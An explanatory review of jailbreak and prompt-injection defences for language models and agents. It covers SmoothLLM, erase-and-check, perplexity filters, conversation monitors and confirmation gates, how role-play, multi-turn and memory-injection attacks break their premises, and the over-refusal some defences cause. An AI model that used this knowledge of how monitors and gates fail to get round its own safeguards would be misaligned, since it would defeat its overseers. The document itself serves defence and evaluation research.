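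The CUSUM rule may also have weakened the monitor. The designers' version can evaluate the meaning of the whole conversation, while the auditors' rule adds up evidence from individual turns. The designers reported a 93% defence success rate on their own collection of split-up attacks. The audit's much lower detection rate could come from the added rule, quieter attacks or the scorers. Half of the conversations used a keyword-based scorer and half used a language model, and the published figures combine them. Pratap and colleagues call separate results for the two scorers the most important follow-up.

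### The model's share of the safety

Pratap and colleagues attribute most of the single-turn safety to the models, writing that a well-trained model without a defence did better than a weakly trained one with any of the five wrappers. The table supports this. The four resistant models gave no harmful answers without a defence, while the lowest rates of harmful answers with a wrapper were 11% for Phi-4 and 28% for Granite.

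Differences between models account for about 90% of the variation in the single-turn table, and differences between the average results of the defences for about 1%. The remaining 9% comes from particular pairings, such as Granite with self-denoised smoothing, and from noise. These percentages are calculated from the table's six columns, since the source does not give any, and they could change considerably with a different choice of models.

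The advantage of a well-trained model on single-turn prompts did not carry over to multi-turn attacks. DeepSeek-R1 was in the safest group on the single-turn test but had the highest ASR on the multi-turn one, and only OLMo stayed near zero on both. The single-turn prompts were public, so developers may have trained the resistant models on some of them or on similar prompts. The single-turn results would then overstate how well those models resist new role-plays.

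### Whether the defence inherits the model's behaviour

Pratap and colleagues claim that a defence always inherits the raw model's behaviour outside its premise. If so, defended and undefended rates would agree apart from noise. In their single-turn table, 13 of the 30 results match exactly, but in all 13 the model refused every prompt with and without the defence.

Their own account of Phi-4 contradicts the claim. If SmoothLLM really raised the ASR from 24% to 38%, the defended system did worse than the raw model instead of inheriting its behaviour. Granite's ASR fell under self-denoised smoothing, which contradicts the claim in the opposite direction and with stronger statistical evidence.

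The claim is nearly true by construction for the perplexity filter, since a filter that never blocks a prompt passes every one to the undefended model. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, yet DeepSeek-R1's attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% under it. Sampling alone can't explain so large an increase, so the two sets of runs probably differed in some way besides the defence. For example, the judge may have been given answers to shortened prompts.

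Elsewhere the paper gives a more careful version of the claim, in which perturbation can actively harm a model with borderline safety training. The general claim would need a similar qualification for each wrapper that changes the prompt.

### How far the results reach

The paper is a preprint that still carries its template's placeholder conference name, so it is unclear whether reviewers have checked it. The researchers ran all six defences in their own pipeline and describe the settings as the designers' defaults, but the CUSUM rule, the perplexity thresholds and the percentage-based deletions differ from what the designers specified.

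The total of 13,800 records also overstates the study's effective size. The 7,800 single-turn records come from 600 combinations of prompt and model, with 13 records for each, so they are not independent. The paper reports a 95% interval of 27% to 38% for erase-and-check's miss rate in the "all unsafe" records, treating all 283 as separate observations. If the three depths mostly repeat the same cases, there are only about 94 independent cases, and the interval widens to roughly 23% to 42%. For the multi-turn test, the paper does not report how many different attacks were used in the 1,000 conversations per model.

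Pratap and colleagues chose prompts that they expected to violate the premises, which suits their question but doesn't show how common such prompts are in real traffic. Their attackers also did not know which defence was in place and did not adapt to it. Adaptive attacks would probably reach higher rates than those in the tables, including on the models that refused all 100 public prompts.

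## How the defences compare when their premises fail

The table compares the main guarantees explained so far. The last column shows whether the defended model can give harmful answers more often than the raw model does.

| Defence | What the proof guarantees | Premise | Who controls the premise | Fallback when it fails | Can it do worse than the raw model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing by hiding tokens | The majority label stays the same | The attacker changes only a few tokens | Attacker | Vote on thinned prompts | Yes |
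| SmoothLLM | A minimum chance that the answer is not a jailbreak | A few character changes break the attack | Attacker, by choosing the prompt | Vote on scrambled prompts | Yes |
| DR-Smoothing | The same | Repaired copies usually lead to refusals | Attacker, by choosing the prompt | Raw model's answer if most copies comply | No |
| Erase-and-check | Detection at least as good as the filter's on the plain request | The attack only adds tokens, up to a limit | Attacker | Filter's label for the whole prompt | No |
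| Calibrated filter | A maximum share of missed attacks | New attacks resemble the calibration attacks | Attacker | Whatever the filter still catches | No |
| CUSUM monitor | Nearly the shortest worst-case delay | Scores fall in harmless conversation and rise in an attack | Attacker for the rise, ordinary users for the fall | Few or late alarms, or too many false ones | No |
| E-process monitor | A maximum chance of a false alarm | Harmless traffic resembles the calibration traffic | Neither attacker nor deployer, but ordinary users | False alarms may exceed the limit | No |

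Attackers have at least partial control over whether the premise holds in six of the seven rows. The deployer chooses the erasure limit, the number of copies and the filter, which determine which attacks the proof covers, but the attacker then chooses the attack. An attack can break a premise even if the attacker doesn't know which defence is in place, as the public prompts in the audit did. The e-process monitor's premise can fail without an attacker, for example when a new group of customers starts asking different questions.

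### Blocking answers and replacing them

The last column depends on what a defence can do to an answer. Erase-and-check, the calibrated filter and the two monitors can only withhold an answer, so they cannot add harmful ones. If a monitor never raises an alarm, the user gets the raw model's answers.

SmoothLLM takes a vote and returns an answer to an altered prompt. The alteration can make a harmful answer more likely, and the vote can then increase that likelihood further. DR-Smoothing uses its vote only to choose between the raw model's answer and a refusal, so it cannot add harmful answers as long as the refusals are genuine. The risk therefore comes from returning answers the raw model would not have given.

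Pratap and colleagues count 11 increases as cases of a defence backfiring. By the same reasoning, five of those increases probably came from the tests, because they occurred under erase-and-check or the perplexity filter.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured the side effects of 11 defences on six open models. One test used unsafe questions with no jailbreak added, so premises about attacks, such as SmoothLLM's, did not apply. Without a defence, the models answered between 7.5% and 31.5% of the questions. In 22 of 65 comparisons, the rate was higher with a defence.

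| Type of defence | Rate higher than without a defence | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Only blocks (perplexity filter, Llama Guard, Self-Exam) | 3 of 18 | 2 points |
| Changes the prompt, adds instructions or has the model reflect on the request (the other eight) | 19 of 47 | 24 points |

The percentages imply about 200 questions per model, so chance could explain differences of several points, but it is unlikely to explain the five increases of nine points or more, all in the second group. The largest was on Llama 3.1, where the share of unsafe questions answered rose from 7.5% without a defence to 31.5% when the model paraphrased them first. Instructions meant to strengthen safe behaviour lowered that share on Phi-3.5 from 31.5% to 7.5%, but raised it on Llama 3.1 from 7.5% to 25.6%.

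SmoothLLM's rates were at most four points below the undefended ones, so it added little protection in this test when its premise failed. On Llama, it also increased response time and energy use by more than 400% and reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 81% to 55%.

### Refusing or answering by default

A deployer has to decide what the system does when it cannot verify that the guarantee's premise holds. Erase-and-check sends any prompt that no check flags to the model, even if the guarantee does not cover that prompt. Refusing when the premise is unverified would be safer but less useful, and how much usefulness is lost depends on how rare attacks are.

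Suppose a check of the premise is inconclusive for 5% of harmless prompts and 60% of attacks, and the raw model gives harmful answers to 40% of those attacks. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 prompts.

| Attacks among the prompts | Harmful answers if the system answers | Harmless prompts refused if it refuses | Harmless refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240 | 450 | 2 |
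| 100 | 24 | 495 | 21 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 500 | 2,100 |

A deployer might accept 2,100 unnecessary refusals to prevent one answer that helps somebody build a weapon, but not to prevent one insulting joke.

Zhang and colleagues found that Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, reduced Mistral's rate of unsafe answers from 28% to 1%. But Mistral then refused 80.8% of safe questions that contained alarming words, up from 0.4%, and 67.7% of ordinary user questions, up from 2%. On Llama, the same defence reduced unsafe answers from 7.5% to 1.5%, while refusals of ordinary questions rose only from 1.6% to 4.4%. Deployers therefore have to measure refusals of safe questions on the model they will use.

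The paper recommends rule-based defences such as the perplexity filter as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because they barely changed scores on reasoning tests. But in its own results, models with the perplexity filter refused 43% to 45% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 3% without it. The filter may have treated these questions so differently from exam questions because users often write short questions, and short texts can have high perplexity.

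### Which premises a program can check

For a system to refuse whenever its premise fails, a program must be able to recognise the failure. No program can do this for premises about how many tokens the attacker added or replaced, because counting the changes requires comparing the received prompt with the plain request, which only the attacker has seen.

Deployers can sometimes make part of a premise true by design. If erase-and-check in suffix mode tries every possible deletion from the end, its guarantee covers suffixes of any length, though a 400-token prompt then takes 400 checks. The guarantee also requires the original request to be present word for word, which no program can confirm.

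SmoothLLM's premise is about how the model reacts to altered copies of a prompt, which a program can observe by sending more of them. If the model refuses nearly all of the copies, the refusal is stable. If it complies with nearly all of them, the prompt could be harmless or an attack that survives the changes, and the program cannot tell which from the votes alone.

A program can't check that a monitor's scores rise during an attack unless it can already detect the attack, which is what the monitor is for. People can check the half of the drift premise that concerns harmless conversations afterwards, by labelling a sample of past conversations. A statistical test can also detect a broad change in traffic since calibration, but a single attacker's prompts may be too few to affect the result.

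Premises about the deployer's own system are much easier to check. A program can confirm that the model, hardware and software are the ones used for calibration, as the detector for leaked model parameters requires. It can also confirm that the fixed instructions placed before the user's text are unchanged.

### Two defences in a row

Deployers can combine defences so that one covers attacks outside the other's premise. How much this helps depends on the overlap:

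*Pr[both premises fail] = Pr[A fails] × Pr[B fails, given that A fails].*

Suppose each premise fails on 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks escape both guarantees. If the same attacks break both premises, 10% escape and the second guarantee adds nothing. If half of the attacks that break one premise also break the other, 5% escape. A deployer cannot determine which case applies from the two individual failure rates alone.

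Even the 1% figure applies only to a fixed mix of attacks. An attacker who finds one attack outside both premises can keep using it, although either defence may still stop it in practice.

Rewording a harmful request as a fluent role-play can break several premises at once:

- Nearly every token differs from the plain request, so smoothing certificates for that request do not cover it.
- No deletion restores the plain request, so the theorem for erase-and-check does not apply.
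- The meaning survives a few changed characters, so SmoothLLM's premise fails.
- The text reads like ordinary writing, so a perplexity filter has nothing to detect.
- If the attacker spreads the role-play over several turns, each turn can look harmless and a monitor's scores may not rise.

The four premises about single prompts fail together because they describe the same kind of attack. Token-level attacks often leave a compact, strange-looking and fragile string, and smoothing, erase-and-check, SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter each rely on at least one of those properties. The monitor is instead meant to catch requests split over several turns, and it fails when the turns look too harmless to raise its scores. Pratap and colleagues chose six defences with different mechanisms so that nobody could dismiss a pattern of failures as one idea failing repeatedly, but the defences' premises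 are still not independent. In their classification, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check both need the attack to occupy a limited part of the prompt, while the perplexity filter and the monitor both need the attack to score differently from harmless text.

The audit ran the same 100 prompts through all five single-turn defences, so its records could show how often a prompt that got past one defence also got past another. But the published tables give only totals for each model and defence.

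Combined defences can also interfere with each other. If a filter receives SmoothLLM's scrambled copies instead of the original prompt, it may miss a harmful request that it would otherwise flag. False alarms can also add up. Two filters that each block 3% of harmless prompts will together block 3% if they make the same mistakes, 5.9% if their mistakes are independent, and 6% if their mistakes never overlap.

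### A bound that holds for every prompt

If a defence's premise does not concern the prompt, an attacker cannot break it by rewording the prompt. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) limits the probability of off-topic answers whatever the user writes. Its example is a health chatbot that a user asks for help with tax fraud.

Their method, VALID, uses a general language model L and a guide model G, which they train only on text about the permitted topic. The guide sees the answer but not the prompt. For a prompt x, the method works as follows:

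1. L writes an answer y of N tokens.
2. The system calculates L(y|x), the probability that L gave to this answer, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives to the same text.
3. It returns the answer if log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, where the deployer chooses k.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then abstains.

The guarantee, for every prompt x and every answer y, is

*Pr[the system returns y] ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).*

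The system can return y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Each attempt therefore produces y with at most that probability, and T attempts produce it at least once with probability at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). The attacker cannot raise this bound by changing the prompt, because the prompt does not appear in it.

For example, take k = 5, one attempt and a 20-token answer. If the answer is off-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, the bound is 2^(100 − 200), or about 10⁻³⁰. If the answer is on-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 16, the bound is 2^(100 − 80), which is far above 1 and so doesn't limit how likely the system is to give the answer.

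VALID abstains when an answer fails its test, and stricter limits make it less useful. On a medical benchmark, the undefended model scored 73.4%. With VALID, the score fell to 66.7% when the bound for every off-topic text in the test set was at most 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% when it was at most 10⁻¹⁰.

The theorem holds for any guide model, but its bound is useful only if the guide gives unwanted answers a very low probability. A useful guarantee therefore depends on the deployer's guide and definition of the domain, rather than on the attacker's prompt. This leaves several gaps, but it is an improvement because the deployer can choose the training data and test the guide in advance.

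The deployer has to define the set of forbidden answers, which is too large to list. Emde and colleagues therefore check the bound on a finite sample of off-topic texts, and an unwanted answer outside that sample may have a much higher bound.

The limit also applies to each answer separately. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a deployer who receives ten requests per second and tolerates one answer from the off-topic sample per year. That limit would be low enough if the sample contained one answer. If it contained 1,000, each with a probability at the limit, the system could give about 315 answers from the sample per year.

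Because the guide does not take the question as input, it can also accept an answer that is on-topic only in another context. Emde and colleagues give the example "Once a year", a sensible answer about tax returns but not about showers. An on-topic answer can also be unsafe, such as dangerous medical advice. They acknowledge that the guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so the method probably cannot align a model.

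VALID can make an answer more likely than it was from L, but only if it is allowed more than one attempt. If the system rejects a share φ of L's answers to a prompt and makes up to T attempts, the probability of each answer that passes the test is multiplied by (1 − φ^T)/(1 − φ). Suppose an off-topic answer passes the test and L gives it 1% of the time. If the system rejects 90% of L's answers and makes up to ten attempts, the user receives that off-topic answer 6.5% of the time. The theorem still holds, but the defended system does worse than L alone on this prompt.

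### Advice in place of a block

In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use a separate model, the guardian, to label each query and explain any concern it flags. The system adds that explanation to the prompt and lets the deployed model answer. They call this a soft gate, in contrast to a hard gate, which replaces the answer with a refusal. The soft gate is meant to avoid unnecessary refusals.

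They describe the safety of this arrangement as an assume-guarantee contract, which gives each component its own obligation:

- The guardian labels at least a share 1 − α of harmful queries as harmful.
- When the guardian labels a query harmful, the deployed model gives a safe answer with probability at least 1 − β.

Under these conditions, the risk with the soft gate is at most the risk with the hard gate plus β. The guardian's error α does not appear in this bound because both designs use the same guardian and miss the same queries. The bound therefore does not show that either defence is better than the raw model. If the guardian missed every harmful query, the soft gate would be no riskier than the hard gate, but neither would offer any protection.

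To estimate the actual risk, a deployer needs both errors. If the model gives harmful answers to a share r of the queries that the guardian misses, the overall rate of harmful answers to harmful queries is at most

*α × r + (1 − α) × β.*

In tests, the guardian identified about 86% of harmful queries, so α was about 0.14. With r = 0.4 and β = 0.05, the bound would be 9.9%, compared with 5.6% for the hard gate. This β is an assumption, because Huang and colleagues report no measurement of it. They tested whether the advice improved answers using harmless queries, such as ones with spelling errors or requests beyond the model's abilities. A deployer can make β zero by forcing a refusal whenever the guardian flags a query, but this turns the soft gate into a hard gate.

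Huang and colleagues also propose estimating β from a sample of N flagged queries and adding a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/2N), where δ is the permitted chance of an unlucky sample. This gives a valid limit on the average failure rate for queries drawn from the same distribution. Their theorem, however, applies the limit to every query, which a limit on the average does not justify. If the model always ignores the advice on one query in 100, its average failure rate can be as low as 1%, but an attacker who finds that query can use it every time.

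## What testing a premise can establish

Some premises are claims about every case of a certain kind. For example, SmoothLLM's strict premise is that every change of at least k characters in a suffix stops the attack. Testing can refute this premise by finding one such change that leaves the attack working, but it can't prove the premise while any such change remains untested. The judge may mistake a confused reply for a jailbreak, so somebody should read the reply and repeat the prompt before counting it as a counterexample.

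Premises about rates are harder to refute. If a premise allows 5% of altered copies to survive, a single survivor is no evidence against it. Eight survivors in 100 independent trials would be unremarkable, since a true rate of 5% produces at least that many 13% of the time. Twelve would be strong evidence against the premise, because a 5% rate produces twelve or more only 0.4% of the time.

### Separate tests for the premise and the outcome

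When a test refutes a premise, the proof no longer applies, but the defence may still work, as erase-and-check's results against role-play attacks in *JailbreakBench* showed. A low attack success rate (ASR) does not show that the premise was true, because the attacks may have failed for another reason. An experimenter therefore has to test the premise and measure the outcome separately.

Alpay and Alpay test a premise in their benchmark for AI agents. In one test, the agent receives a document containing a secret that the user is not allowed to see, along with an instruction to reveal it. The program records whether the defence removed the secret before the model read the document, and then whether the secret appeared in the answer. The table covers 16 attacks per defence, eight on each of two small models.

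| Defence | Secret removed beforehand | Secret revealed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Removal of unauthorised records | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The filter never removed the secret. Outcomes were slightly better with it than with no defence, but any benefit came from something else, such as deleting the instruction to reveal the secret, or from chance. The defence in the last row removed the secret every time, which explains the zero in that row.

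### How much a run without failures shows

If a defence fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
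| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Testing alone needs about three million trials without a failure to support a bound of one in a million. A theorem can give such a bound without any trials if its premise is true.

The formula requires the number of independent trials, which may be far smaller than the number of records. The audit's perplexity filter, for example, flagged none of 3,000 records, but these came from only 100 prompts. If one reference model scored the prompts, each prompt had the same perplexity whichever model answered it, and any prompt that passed the lowest of the five thresholds also passed the others. The records then contain only 100 separate results, so the upper bound on the filter's detection rate is about 3% rather than 0.1%. Even at 3%, the filter would be useless against such prompts.

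In other experiments, repeated records add some information. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of records, m is the number of records per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same prompt. With 3,000 records and 30 per prompt, a correlation of 0.1 gives about 770 effective trials, 0.5 gives about 190, and 1 gives 100. If no record contains a failure, the data show no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count prompts.

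Even a correct bound applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 defeats the defence, a random sample of 100 will include no such prompt about 90% of the time, but an attacker who finds one can use it in every attempt. Hand-picked test prompts are not a random sample of any defined population, so it is unclear which prompts the bound covers.

### Certified risk over a stated set of conversations

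Researchers can make the population clear by defining it in advance. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this for conversations of five questions in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*. They took 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. For each goal they generated 100 related questions that were less openly harmful, which allows about nine billion sequences of five different questions per goal.

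The researchers then defined several rules for drawing a conversation at random. One picks questions independently and sometimes adds jailbreak text. Another adapts to the model's replies, and tends to move closer to the harmful goal after an answer and further from it after a refusal. For each goal and rule, they drew 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether the model ever gave the harmful information. From the number of conversations in which it did, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of harmful conversations under that rule, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which is valid for any sample size.

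The table gives the median lower and upper limits across the 40 cybercrime goals.

| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreak text | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 39–68% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 57–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 54–81% |

These certificates assume that conversations are drawn independently from the stated distribution, which holds because the experimenters draw them themselves. Only the judge remains to be checked, since the intervals describe how often GPT-4o labels a conversation harmful.

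An attacker can draw questions by the same rule, so the best available attack must succeed at least as often as the lower limit. The upper limit does not apply to an attacker who chooses questions in some other way. That choice makes a large difference in the table, where the adaptive rule raised both limits for Claude Sonnet 4 well above those for random questions.

A low rate of harmful conversations also gives less protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. In chemistry and biology, Claude's median interval for that rate was 0.1% to 10.6%, which corresponds to one harmful conversation in 50. If the true rate is 2%, an attacker who draws 50 conversations has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

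With 50 draws, the experiment could not have certified any model as very safe. Even if no conversations had been harmful, the upper limit would have been 7.1%. This is higher than the formula above gives because half of the 5% error in a two-sided interval is assigned to the lower limit. The study also produced 1,360 intervals for its five models, and at the 95% level up to about 68 of them can be expected to miss the true rate.

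Wang and colleagues certify models that have no added defences. Running the same procedure with and without a wrapper would give an interval for the defended system and show how much of its safety comes from the wrapper.

### The same prompts with and without the defence

A defended model can have a low ASR because it would have resisted the attack even without the defence. In another of Alpay and Alpay's tests, a document tells the model to print a marker. The undefended models never did so, which means that the ASR of zero for four of the five defences is no evidence that those defences work. The same problem arises with the four models in the audit that refused every single-turn prompt.

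The remedy is to run the same prompts with and without the defence and compare the results prompt by prompt. In the audit, attacks on Phi-4 succeeded on 24 of 100 prompts without SmoothLLM and on 38 with it, but several patterns of individual changes would produce those totals. The p-values below assume that, if SmoothLLM made no difference, a prompt whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction.

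| Jailbreaks only with SmoothLLM | Jailbreaks only without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 24 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 38 | 24 | 0.1 |

The first pattern would be very strong evidence of harm and the last would be weak. The audit's published totals can't distinguish them.

A second undefended run shows how many results change by chance alone. For a wrapper with several parts, the comparison also needs versions with each part switched off. *JailbreakBench* lacked these versions for erase-and-check.

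### Varying the strength of the defence

Most defences have a setting that determines how much they intervene, such as the share of characters SmoothLLM changes or the number of tokens erase-and-check deletes. Varying this setting tests the proposed mechanism. If character changes break an attack, changing more characters should lower the attack success rate. If the attack is a 20-token suffix and the filter detects only the plain request, detection should rise sharply once erase-and-check is set to delete up to 20 tokens. Pratap and colleagues recommend such sweeps for premises about where an attack sits in the prompt.

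A flat result suggests that the mechanism is not engaging with the attack, but it can have other causes.

| Other cause of a flat result | Check |
|---|---|
| The strongest setting was still too weak | Extend the range |
| The weakest setting already had the full effect | Include a run with the setting at zero |
| The model refuses the prompts anyway | Use prompts that succeed without the defence |
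| The defence stops some attacks and helps others | Compare results prompt by prompt |
| All settings reuse the same answers | Generate new answers for each setting |
| The changes miss the relevant part of the prompt | Change or delete text elsewhere |
| The sample is too small | Work out the smallest change it could detect |

With 100 independent answers per setting and an attack success rate near 50%, chance alone can produce differences of up to about 14 points between settings.

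The most useful check is to repeat the sweep with an attack that satisfies the premise, such as a short machine-optimised suffix. If the attack success rate drops with the suffix but stays flat with a role-play, the experimental setup works and the mechanism probably doesn't affect the role-play. If the rate stays flat with both, the experiment may be faulty.

A falling ASR can mislead too, if heavy scrambling simply makes every prompt unintelligible. The sweep should therefore include harmless prompts.

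### Two agent defences that both score zero

An experimenter can also strengthen the attack while the defence stays fixed. Yin (2026) did this in *The Same Zero* for an AI agent that can transfer money, send email and delete files. In the attacks, outside text enters the agent's memory and calls for an action the user never requested. An attack succeeds only if the test system performs the action.

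Yin built four defences:

- *Prompt hardening* tells the model to ignore instructions in outside text and to take no high-risk action without an explicit request.
- A *keyword filter* looks for words such as "transfer" and "delete".
- A *confirmation gate* allows a high-risk action only if the platform has recorded the user's confirmation. The model cannot write to this record.
- A *parameter sandbox* checks the details of each action, such as the recipient, against permitted values.

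Yin tested each defence alone and in two stacks of equal size, using DeepSeek-chat as the model. The tests included 30 malicious scenarios, each with 12 versions of the attack (360 attacks in all), and 20 harmless scenarios.

| Defence | Model proposed the harmful action | Attack succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Prompt hardening | 21.9% | 0% | 0% |
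| Keyword filter | 49.2% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Confirmation gate | 49.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Parameter sandbox | 49.4% | 6.7% | 100% |
| Stack of gate and sandbox | 49.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Stack of hardening and filter | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |

Both stacks score zero, but for different reasons. With the gate and sandbox, the model proposed the harmful action in half of the attacks, and the defence blocked it every time because no confirmation was on record. With hardening and the filter, the model proposed the action in nearly a quarter of the attacks, but it usually left out details the system needed to carry it out, such as the recipient.

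The test sample is the only evidence for prompt hardening, whereas an engineer can also check the gate by reading its code. No successes in 360 independent attacks would put an upper bound of 0.8% on the attack success rate. But if the 12 versions of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent cases and the bound is 9.5%. For the gate, if the code refuses every high-risk action without a recorded confirmation, and the attacker cannot create one, then the attacker cannot get such an action through without a real confirmation, whatever the model proposes.

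The comparison is less striking than the matching zeros suggest, because the stack with prompt hardening also completed none of the harmless tasks. Any system that never acts has an attack success rate of zero, and a deployer would notice the inaction without having to investigate what produced the zero.

Yin then let an attacker learn why each attack had failed and rewrite it, over seven rounds. The cumulative ASR rose to 83.3% for the keyword filter and 30% for the sandbox, but stayed at zero for prompt hardening and the gate. Yin predicted that a strong enough attack would break prompt hardening and tried to break it with prompts that demanded complete details. These also failed, so the prediction is still unconfirmed on this test.

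Neither defence kept its ASR of zero on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, an established benchmark for agents that use tools. In 576 attacks, the ASR was 4.3% without a defence, 1.9% (11 successes) with hardening and the filter, and 0.5% (three successes) with the gate and sandbox. Chance could explain the difference between the two defences (p = 0.056). The official checks also missed 11 attacks across the experiment, which could change this comparison. The gate and sandbox lowered the share of tasks completed from 86.6% to 79.7%.

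In this test, the gate compared payees with a list of six known account numbers instead of looking for a recorded confirmation. All three attacks that got through changed a password, an action with no payee to check. On the benchmark's travel, office and messaging tasks, the stack's attack success rate was about the same as with no defence. One cause was that the gate looked for a field called "recipient" but the email tool called it "recipients", so the gate never checked the addresses. In these cases the structural guarantee did not apply, and the user got the raw model's behaviour.

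### Forged confirmations

The confirmation gate's premise is that the attacker cannot write to the platform's record. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, designed a related gate that tracks the source of each of an agent's memories and limits what the agent may do based on it. With intact records, no unauthorised high-risk action passed in their tests. Yin cites their finding that the attack success rate was 8.8% when 10% of the confirmations were forged, but did not repeat this test on the new stacks.

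If the 10% figure means that one attack in ten came with a forged confirmation, then 88% of those attacks succeeded. The overall rate was low only because the premise rarely failed in the experiment. An attacker who could forge confirmations would do so every time, and the attack success rate would then be close to 88%.

*The Same Zero* is a preprint by a single author, Yin, who also built the main test and the defences. Only language models checked Yin's classification of defences. Yin reports that 10 out of 10 predictions about how defences would behave were correct, but 16 predictions were fixed in advance. The paper gives results for 12 of them and treats two of those as corrections to the classification, so the record is 10 out of 12, with four results unknown. The claim that the classification predicts failures depends on this record, but the argument that a zero needs an explanation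 does not.

### The Defense Trilemma

Tests cannot prove that a defence stops every attack. Two recent papers argue that for some defences no proof is possible either, though their theorems also depend on premises.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Every prompt has a score for how harmful the model's response would be, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. They prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

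- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It is complete, so every prompt is safe after rewriting.

The proof also assumes that the score varies continuously, that some prompts are safe and some unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected (it does not split into separate pieces). For example, let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let each prompt's score be the number itself, and let τ = 0.5. The wrapper has to leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not below the threshold.

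Dropping any one property removes the conflict. A wrapper that maps every number at or above 0.5 to 0 is complete and leaves safe prompts unchanged, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. A wrapper that replaces every prompt with the same safe one is continuous and complete, but useless because it replaces safe prompts too.

The basic theorem guarantees only one kind of failure, a prompt whose score exactly equals the threshold. If responses at that level are harmless, the failure does no damage. A stronger theorem shows that some prompts stay strictly above the threshold, but only if the score rises faster near the boundary than the wrapper can lower it. If the wrapper moves prompts in the direction in which the score changes fastest, this condition cannot hold and the stronger theorem does not apply.

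Real prompts are also discrete sequences of tokens, so the space of prompts is not obviously connected. Bhatt and colleagues answer that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of measured scores. But the boundary point given by the theorem may then lie between real prompts, where no user can send it. They also prove a separate theorem for finite sets, without using a surface: a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is a mild restriction, since such a wrapper already does so whenever it replaces a harmful prompt with a safe one.

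The experiments show where the premises matter. They used 82 recorded scores from GPT-3.5, of which 66 were above the threshold and so counted as unsafe. The main check used a "wrapper" that changes nothing, so those 66 points stayed unsafe by definition. A second wrapper moved every point almost sideways, neither towards safety nor away from it. The stronger theorem predicted that three points would stay unsafe, and 68 did, including those three. When the researchers let the wrapper jump up to eight steps across the grid of scores, no unsafe points remained. The theorem assumes a continuous wrapper, and this one was not continuous, so the result doesn't contradict it.

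The paper lists what its theorems do not cover, including safety training, filters that block prompts or answers, combinations of defences, and human review. The theorems also do not cover most of the defences compared earlier. Erase-and-check either passes or blocks a prompt, which makes it discontinuous, and SmoothLLM alters safe prompts and votes on the answers.

### Vassilev's theorem on finite guardrails

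Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims more broadly that every finite set of guardrails will have some prompts that evade it. NIST, the US standards agency where he works, announced the result in June 2026 as a reason to stop treating AI security as a task that a developer can finish.

The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It concerns a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and has a valid proof:

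1. For a prompt x and a number n, take the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n".
2. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, but infinitely many unacceptable prompts. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts such a statement, and then outputs the prompt.
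4. This program needs to store little more than the number n, so for large n it is shorter than n.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n would have output x, and the statement that the checker accepted would be false.

The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker can't verify any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

The unprovable truths are about the length of the shortest program that produces a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that there are prompts that evade any policy, but the proof does not contain that step. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program for it. The paper even defines the prompts in the proof as those that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks.

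The broad claim also needs a condition about usefulness, because a guardrail that blocks every prompt is finite and no prompt evades it. A system that accepts only ten approved questions is nearly as restrictive and equally hard to evade by rewording. A theorem about useful systems would have to specify which harmless prompts the guardrails must let through, as the Defense Trilemma does.

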